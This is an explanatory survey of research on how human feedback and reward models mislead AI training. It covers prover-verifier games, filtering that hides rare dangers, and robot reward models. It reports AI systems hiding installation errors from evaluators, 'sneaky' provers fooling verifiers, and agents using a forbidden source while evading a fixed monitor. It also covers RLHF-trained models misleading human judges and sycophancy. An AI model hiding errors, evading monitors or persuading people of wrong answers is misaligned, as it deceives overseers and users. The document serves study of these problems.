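A language model can write out the reasoning behind a solution for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They measured legibility by how accurately people with limited time judged whether solutions were correct. Legible text in this sense is close to what the earlier sections call evaluable, whereas legible motion only has to reveal a goal.

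The OpenAI researchers first trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from before the training, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on the problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a person's check matters most.

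To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Ideally, the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a prover that is trying to fool it (soundness).

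In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. Then the prover learns to play two roles, depending on its instructions. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

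In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer, the father's age, is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36, which a reader can catch by checking the multiplication. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

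Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the game where the verifier moves first, a stable outcome exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and real training is not guaranteed to reach a stable outcome. In practice, when the researchers prioritized correctness for the helpful prover and incorrectness for the sneaky prover over being convincing, the two provers' solutions quickly took on different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of the errors.

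The verifier's size also mattered. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Intermediate sizes worked, but the researchers did not tune the settings separately for each size, so better tuning might have made the other sizes work too.

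### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model are also easier for people to check. They had 75 contractors judge solutions with a limit of 45 seconds each, left out four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, and far more of them were correct.

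The legible model was correct less often than the model trained for correctness alone, gaining only half as much accuracy from training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the legible model solved 60% of the problems and the other model 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points.

The evidence that people can resist misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. If the result is real, the sneaky prover was learning to fool both people and the small model it trained against. The helpful solutions became easier to check,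 but that doesn't mean a person could trust every solution that was equally clear.

Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might be avoidable. Their model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pushing it to write simply also pushed it to reason simply. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its work into a clear proof.

Kim and Lee used smaller models to train a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. On a test set of 1,024 math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained with the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. Separating the two tasks may not explain the whole difference because, as Kim and Lee point out, the ordinary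 model also had no chance to reason privately before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people, but observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

A faithful translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which here are 43% of the total. Kim and Lee discourage the translator from making these too convincing, but this requires knowing the right answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues' method has the same requirement, and both teams worked only with grade-school math. A question about how a robot should treat its owner may have no answer key to train against.

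The translation also doesn't record how the solver reached its answer. This doesn't matter for a math problem, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the solver found it. But suppose the household robot's software writes a clear case for carrying the knives to the sink by the shortest route. The robot's owner can check that the route is short and that nobody is in the way. If the software chose the route without considering people, its case could be just as clear, and the owner would have no warning of what the robot will do when a child is in the way.

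## What evaluators miss when bad or hidden behavior is left out

A developer can limit what evaluators see by leaving out some behaviors or by showing only part of each one. The household robot's owner might never receive a clip in which a child walks up to the table, so the reward model's estimate of how dangerous that situation is would be a guess. Or every clip might come from a camera that can't see behind the stack of bowls, so the reward model would be trained on some wrong answers about cracked plates.

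### One dangerous case in 10,000

Rare dangers are easy to miss even without a filter. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 of the robot's behaviors is dangerous and the owner judges 5,000 behaviors chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is dangerous is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Now suppose the developer removes half of all clips because they look confusing. If confusing clips are as likely to be dangerous as the others, this removes half of the dangerous clips too. Dangerous clips are still 1 in 10,000 of those that remain, so 5,000 queries still have a 39% chance of including at least one. The developer only has to produce twice as many clips to end up with the same number after filtering.

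A different filter might remove 90% of the dangerous clips and almost nothing else. Dangerous clips would then make up 1 in 100,000 of those left, and the chance of including one in 5,000 queries would fall to about 5%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30,000 queries without this filter and 300,000 with it. Yet the filter removes fewer than one clip in 10,000, so a developer who checked only how many clips got through would think it harmless. A developer could create such a filter by accident. A clip of a robot carrying knives past a child is likely to show a crowded, fast-moving scene unlike the training recordings, and a rule that excludes clips for any one of these features would remove it.

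Including a dangerous clip helps only if the owner recognizes the danger. Suppose the owner recognizes it in every dangerous clip that passes the filter, but in only 20% of those the filter would remove. Without the filter, 5,000 queries contain 0.5 dangerous clips on average, of which the owner correctly rejects 0.14 and wrongly approves 0.36. With the filter, the owner correctly rejects 0.05 and wrongly approves none. The filter prevents more wrong answers than right ones, so a developer might reasonably keep it. But the robot is then very unlikely to learn about the danger from its owner, so the developer needs another way to judge dangerous clips.

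A deliberate search can find rare cases much faster than random sampling, as ReQueST's search did in the navigation task. But evaluators will still miss those cases if a filter removes them first.

### Reward models that have seen mostly success

In robotics, much of the filtering happens before anyone trains a reward model. Researchers have mostly collected recordings for robots to imitate, so they discarded the failed attempts. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models built on such data score bad behavior too highly.

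Tian and colleagues tested three models that score a video of a robot against a written instruction. ReWiND learns from successful recordings and from altered copies of them that stand in for failures. Dopamine is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, further trained to estimate how far a task has progressed. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score the frames. The researchers checked the scores against RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites have robots attempt the same task under similar conditions and rate each attempt from 0 to 100. Across 723 tasks, they measured how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator.

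On pick-and-place tasks, accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It fell to the low or middle 0.60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to 0.52–0.62 for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard. In an example from the researchers' laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising, apparently because the lid was still getting closer to the table.

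Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of common failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures are obvious, as when a robot grabs the wrong object. Videos didn't help with the hardest tasks, but accuracy on tool use and pouring improved by about 10% when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt. To get these scores, the researchers ran GVL ten times and kept a set that matched the human evaluator's judgment of which attempt was better.

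### Missing failures or harder tasks

These results fit the idea that reward models need more failures in their training data, but they don't show that a shortage of them caused the decline from pick-and-place to tool use. The finer details and longer sequences of actions in tool use could also explain it. Tian and colleagues do not report how many failures of each kind the models had trained on, so we can't tell whether tool-use failures were the scarcest. The test included only 47 tool-use tasks, against 427 for pick-and-place, so the tool-use figures are less certain.

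The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test, so they may have helped partly by showing GVL what evaluators cared about in each task. Successful examples might have done some of this too, but the comparison didn't include them. Tian and colleagues also consider whether cameras miss too much, such as forces and sounds, but reply that people judge the same behavior accurately without feeling the forces. That is a fair point, although an evaluator standing next to a robot can notice things its cameras don't record.

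Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Robometer*. They trained one reward model only to estimate progress in successful attempts. A second model also learned to pick the better of two videos, but its training data included no real failures. The worse video in such a pair can be made from a successful recording, for instance by playing part of it backward. They trained a third model the same way but added real or simulated failures to the data. The table shows how well each model ranked attempts of different quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

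| Training | Simulated tasks | Real robots in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Adding failures improved the rankings in both settings. In new scenes, learning from comparisons raised the score by 0.23, and adding failures raised it by only another 0.10. In the simulated tasks, adding failures also more than doubled the training data, which may explain some of the gain.

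Developers can easily produce failures in simulation. For *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a simulated robot collide with things by turning off its collision avoidance, and miss objects by shifting the point where its gripper closed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reward model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best of the other models they tested. We can't tell from this comparison how much the failures contributed to the lower error, because their model also had the advantage of being trained and tested on data from the same sources.

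Even a reward model trained on many failures may not recognize unfamiliar ones. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept everything a robot-control model did in simulation, which gave them 124,354 attempts at 85 tasks, about 70% of them failures. They tested how well existing reward models could tell success from failure, averaging the accuracy on successes and on failures so that guessing would score 50%. DenseReward scored 62% and Robometer 71%, although both had been trained on failures. The researchers' own model scored 98%, but it had been trained on the same tasks in the same simulator. *RoboReward* (2026), which compares 22 models, also reports large and uneven gaps in performance across robots and scenes.

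Missing failures therefore seem to be part of the problem, but nobody has measured how much of the decline on harder tasks they explain. To find out, researchers could vary the share of failures for each kind of task while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The results so far also suggest that a reward model needs failures like those its own robot will produce, and a developer can get many of these by keeping the failures it now throws away.

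### What a terminal log hides

More examples of failure won't help if the camera is badly placed, because the owner sees only part of what happened and will approve some of the failures. Researchers call this partial observability. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches a system under these conditions.

In the main example, a software agent installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. If it tries, it can log any errors as usual or add a command that hides them. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

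Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts another r, which is 1 in the calculations below. The evaluator scores an ambiguous log by averaging over what might have happened. If they think a hidden failure is 50% likely, a log that mentions only the drivers gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.

The table compares each option's average true reward with its average apparent reward, the evaluator's estimate. In the even-odds case, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the long-odds case, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

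| After installing the drivers, the agent | Even odds, true | Even odds, apparent | Long odds, true | Long odds, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors. But hiding errors looks better to the evaluator, because a visible failure gets −4 and a hidden one gets −2. RLHF trains the agent toward whatever looks best, so it learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent's behavior has a higher apparent reward than the truly best behavior and that the evaluator overestimates it by more on average. In this example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

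Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/(5 + r), or about 83% in this example. With even odds, an evaluator who was 90% sure of a hidden failure would therefore teach the agent to log its errors. With long odds, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the same suspicion makes stopping look like a hidden failure, so the agent makes a visible attempt that will probably fail.

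In overjustification, the agent gives up true reward in a way that makes the evaluator underestimate that reward less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A household robot might similarly bring its owner every plate to show that none are cracked.

When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing successfully, the agent doesn't learn to stop, however suspicious the evaluators are. A hidden attempt either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, so it looks better than stopping on average as long as success is possible. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

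Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the behavior that looks best is not truly the best. The argument starts from the fact that, on average,

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

The behavior that looks best to evaluators has a higher apparent reward than the truly best behavior, but a lower true reward. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes unlimited feedback, evaluators who choose according to the usual formula, and observations determined entirely by what happened. In simulations of the CUDA example, the learned behavior switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

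### When the same feedback fits different rewards

A learner could do better if it knew what the evaluator could see and how they interpreted it, but it still might not be able to work out what the evaluator wants. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The evaluator's feedback on that log reveals only the average value they place on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

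Suppose the evaluator considers an ordinary success and a success with the error-hiding command equally likely, and values both at 10. They would give the same feedback if they valued the first at 0 and the second at 20. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would hide errors, and further feedback on the same kind of log would never correct it. In general, feedback can't distinguish two reward functions if their expected totals differ by the same constant for everything the evaluator might see.

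Some partial views don't cause this problem. In another example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work, which leaves no message if it succeeds. If a log mentions only Python, the agent could have stopped there or installed NumPy silently. But the learner can tell from feedback on other logs how much the evaluator values stopping after Python, so it can work out the value of a silent success from the average.

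Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behavior. A learner that accounted for what the evaluator could see chose correctly in three of them. In the even-odds CUDA case, it still hid errors because the feedback fit more than one reward function. The same ambiguity exists with long odds, where the researchers attribute the correct choice to luck.

Their method also requires a complete description of the evaluator's beliefs about everything that might have happened, which is unrealistic outside small examples. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing only the features that people care about, such as whether a plate is cracked. In an early experiment they mention, evaluators thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. A learner that accounted for this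 mistaken belief could treat their approval as approval of grasping the ball, not of holding a hand in front of it.

A simple version of the idea is to train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. Suppose the household robot's sensors detect every crack, but the owner can't see behind the bowls. A reward model trained on the sensor data will learn to predict that the owner approves of cracks there. If it is trained only on the owner's camera view, it can learn that the owner dislikes cracks from other clips where they are visible. The developer can then apply the model to the full sensor data, including what happens behind the bowls.

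This can work only if the owner sometimes recognizes a cracked plate. Lang and Forré require the same for every bad feature that can occur. A filter that removed all clips with visible cracks would therefore also prevent the developer from correcting for the camera's position. The proposal is still theoretical, and a real reward model might not apply what it learned from camera images to sensor data.

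Evaluators may also see a whole interaction but fail to foresee its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from partial observability and proposes hindsight feedback, which accounts for what happens afterward. An owner who sees a plate with a hairline crack might approve it today and change their mind when it breaks a week later.

### Why training moves toward the gaps

A reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar behavior may do little damage until a system starts searching for behavior that the model rates highly. Suppose the familiar ways of clearing a table are worth 5, and the reward model rates them correctly. The unfamiliar ways are all dangerous and worth −10, but the model has no information about them, so its ratings are random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If a robot considers 10 unfamiliar ways, the highest rating will be about 3 on average, and the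 robot will usually choose a familiar way. If it considers 1,000, the highest rating will be about 6.5, and the robot will probably choose something dangerous, because a wider search tends to find larger overestimates even when the reward model is no worse.

Training can also make a rare behavior common. Developers often add a penalty to RLHF that discourages the system from departing from its original behavior. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each behavior by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose a behavior originally occurs once in 10,000 times and the reward model scores it 10 units above everything else. With β = 1, it will occur about 69% of the time after training. So even if evaluators seldom saw a behavior, developers can't assume it will stay rare.

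Liang and colleagues saw training reinforce such a mistake in an experiment with a real robot. They compared Robometer with a RoboReward model that often gave the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and encouraged the robot to repeat the error. The robot's success rate rose from 20% before training to 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

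Collecting new feedback during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, can correct mistakes about behavior that evaluators haven't seen. Once the robot starts using a dangerous shortcut often, random queries will soon include clips of it, unless a filter removes them. But if the danger is outside the camera's view, the owner will approve these clips too, which will reinforce the shortcut.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The models also had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. Before training, they used the forbidden source for fewer than 1% of the questions. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, they used it for more than 99%. For 5% to 15% of the questions, depending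 on the model, they presented the forbidden information as an ordinary search result. In a role-playing test of whether models would admit to mistakes or hidden motives, however, the largest model's rate of deception fell from 69% to 31% after training.

The models easily evaded a separate monitor model that checked for violations but didn't learn during training. With this fixed monitor, the two smaller models still used the forbidden source more than 99% of the time, and the largest did so 37% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained the monitor along with the agent. Their monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and must quote evidence for any accusation. Another model checks whether the quotation is real and supports the accusation. If both are true, the agent loses reward.

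With this method, all three models stopped using the forbidden source. They answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before training. A monitor with only 3 billion parameters worked about as well for the largest model. However, the rules clearly labeled the forbidden source, and the record showed every use of it. Such a monitor would not detect a cracked plate that none of the household robot's cameras or sensors had recorded.

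## What happens when evaluators misjudge what they see

A person can see everything that matters in a clip and still draw the wrong conclusion. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but if the mistakes tend in one direction, asking more questions can increase the robot's confidence in a false conclusion.

### Errors that don't average out

Suppose the household robot is learning whether its owner cares more about plates or about speed, and at first considers both equally likely. We can measure its belief by the log-odds, ln(P(plates)/P(speed)), which start at 0. If the robot assumes that the owner's answers are right 95% of the time, each answer moves the log-odds by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, toward the option it supports. The 95% matches the correction that Christiano and colleagues used, because they assumed that 10% of answers were random, and half of those would be right by luck.

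Now suppose that the owner cares more about plates, but something about the clips misleads them and only 30% of their answers are right. The average change in the log-odds per answer is

0.3 × 2.94 − 0.7 × 2.94 ≈ −1.18

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. After ten answers, seven of them wrong, the robot considers it 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as likely that its owner prefers speed.

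By contrast, the owner who lost track of the long recordings and guessed 60% of the time made random errors, and 70% of their answers were right. On average, each of their answers moves the log-odds by 1.18 in the correct direction. After ten answers, seven of them right, the robot favors the correct conclusion but is still far too confident, with odds of 130,000 to 1 instead of about 30 to 1. With 25 answers, the majority is right about 98% of the time for this owner and about 2% of the time for the misled one.

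If the robot knew that the misled owner was right only 30% of the time, it could treat each answer as evidence for the opposite. Each answer would then give it 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.12 bits of information, the same as an answer from the owner who is right 70% of the time.

This works only if the owner's answers depend on what they want. An owner who can't see the cracked plate picks the fast clip regardless of what they want, so the robot gains nothing by reversing the answer.

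A developer who measures accuracy across all questions may not notice the problem. If 5% of questions are misleading, and the owner is right on 30% of those and 95% of the rest, overall accuracy is about 92%. A robot that assumed 92% accuracy on every question would move, on average, almost 1 nat in the wrong direction with each answer to a misleading question.

Adding more evaluators doesn't correct a bias they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They point out that averaging would not remove such a shift, even if each rater worked independently. Correlated errors would also make extra answers less informative. By a standard statistical formula, 100 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as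 nine independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test whether stress has this effect, but they have not measured it.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

*Human irrationality* simulates people and a robot that infers their rewards from their behavior. When the robot mistook a systematic bias for random noise, it could end up with worse beliefs than it started with. But if it modeled the bias correctly, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whatever speed they prefer, so the robot learns nothing about that preference from watching them. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like to go fast, but stays in the lane if they prefer to go slowly. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

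How accurate a model of the evaluator has to be depends on the evaluator's biases. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small, adversarially chosen bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. They also found reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The second result is reassuring for ordinary mistakes, but less so once training begins, because training reinforces behavior that evaluators overrate and so may select for behavior that exploits the most damaging biases.

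Evaluators may also have had fewer options than the learner assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't account for this will learn that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot updates strongly toward the opposite of what the person wants.

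### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a well-known early example. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the robot had a grip. The evaluators were watching a flat image and misjudged the depth.

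The camera angle was partly to blame, as with the plate behind the bowls, but here the hand was in plain view. Allowing for random answers could not have fixed the problem, because anyone watching the same video was likely to make the same mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth, which made the behavior easier to judge without changing the robot or the task.

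In the Atari game Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level with answers from people, but with answers from a program that knew the score, it eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be too confusing to evaluate. On most of the other games, human answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often produced results comparable to those from 40% fewer program answers. A developer can make up for this loss by asking more questions, but more approvals of the robot hand's trick would only have reinforced it.

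### Training models that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF could teach language models to mislead evaluators without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's official tests, 34 on average.

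For the reading task, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests.

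Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

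| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the general reward, evaluators approved 70.2% of the wrong answers. The remaining share, about 30%, is the figure used in the log-odds calculation, and it includes cases where the evaluator was unsure, which Wen and colleagues counted as rejections.

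The evaluators used the full three minutes to read answers from the model both before and after its training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. In each setup, the error rate rose for at least 71% of them.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's made-up evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, the trained model wrote denser code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One evaluator wrote four tests and was persuaded that a program was correct when it passed them all, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

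### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious faults in the training setup probably caused much of this effect. They examined the code for the reading task and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Without the story, the reward models could score an argument on whether it sounded right, but not on whether the story supported it. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

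The model in training didn't have the whole story either, because the code cut each one off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the answer can still get a higher reward by arguing more persuasively.

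They then fixed the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which handles longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In one test, they removed the story text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but some of the original result must have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

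Chandna and colleagues did not repair the other two setups. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers less convincing.

The original authors replied that common training software cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to simulate people with too little time to check a long reference. They stood by their description of the effect as unintended, but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

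The point about time is reasonable, but the study's evaluators had three minutes with the full passage, while the reward model had no passage. Cutting off inputs may be common, but a developer who knew that this had made most questions unanswerable would presumably fix it before training. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when rewards are assigned without access to the facts than of what RLHF usually does.

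### What the dispute leaves standing

The critique concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, not how people judged the outputs. Even before RLHF trained the models to win approval, experienced evaluators with some means of checking approved 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. The comparison after RLHF also shows that wrong outputs can become more convincing to the same people, whatever made the model produce them.

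Those judgments can become almost worthless as training data. After training with the general reward, about half the model's answers were correct, and evaluators were wrong 48.2% of the time. If they approved 70% of the wrong answers, they approved roughly 74% of the correct ones, so each verdict carried only about 0.001 bits of information about whether the answer was correct. A learner that knew their error rate could not recover the truth by reversing their verdicts, because they were wrong only about half the time, unlike the misled owner in the log-odds calculation, who was reliably wrong.

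Researchers do not yet know how often RLHF makes this problem worse when the reward model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgments. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. Both teams' results suggest that a model is less likely to learn to persuade people of wrong answers when its reward depends on being correct.

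### From a shared leaning to a trained habit

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is further evidence that training can amplify a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes sycophancy more common.

Suppose a user states something false, and a model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores one unit higher than every correction, the exp(reward/β) formula with β = 1 gives an agreement rate of about 54% after training. If every correction scores one unit higher, the rate falls to about 14%. Rewarding agreement has little effect when the model seldom agrees before training, since a starting rate of 1% would rise only to 2.7%.

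Real scores vary from reply to reply, so average scores don't always determine whether training increases sycophancy. A few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make sycophancy more common under strong training, even if corrections score better on average. Conversely, when the reward model learns from comparisons, a few strong preferences for a correction can outweigh a larger number of mild preferences for agreement.

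Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

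This experiment measured reward models, not people. A reward model may favor agreement because its raters did, or because it doesn't reliably score accurate replies higher. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer replies that match a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Because a rater might share the user's misconception, the researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, but they have not tested this.

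They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. As in the log-odds calculation, the developer has to know where the error lies, which here means reliably detecting false agreement during training.

### Judging answers that people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no way to verify an answer. High school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of five groups of 25 participants saw different material alongside the answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the table's rates for wrong answers can be calculated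 from the other two columns.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An explanation of why it is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

No group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest, because people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall. The two groups differed mainly in their mistakes, with people who saw the full reasoning accepting more of the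 wrong answers and people who saw the arguments for and against rejecting more of the correct ones.

Each group made only about 200 judgments, so a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The low accuracy in every group is the more dependable finding, although the researchers deliberately chose people who would struggle to check the answers. A reward model trained on these judgments would pick up some random error and, from most groups, a tendency to approve wrong answers.

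### Answers without a settled view

Evaluators sometimes have no settled preference but answer anyway because the task requires an answer. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Unlike the answers discussed so far, they have no underlying fact or preference that would make them right or wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine people's ratings.

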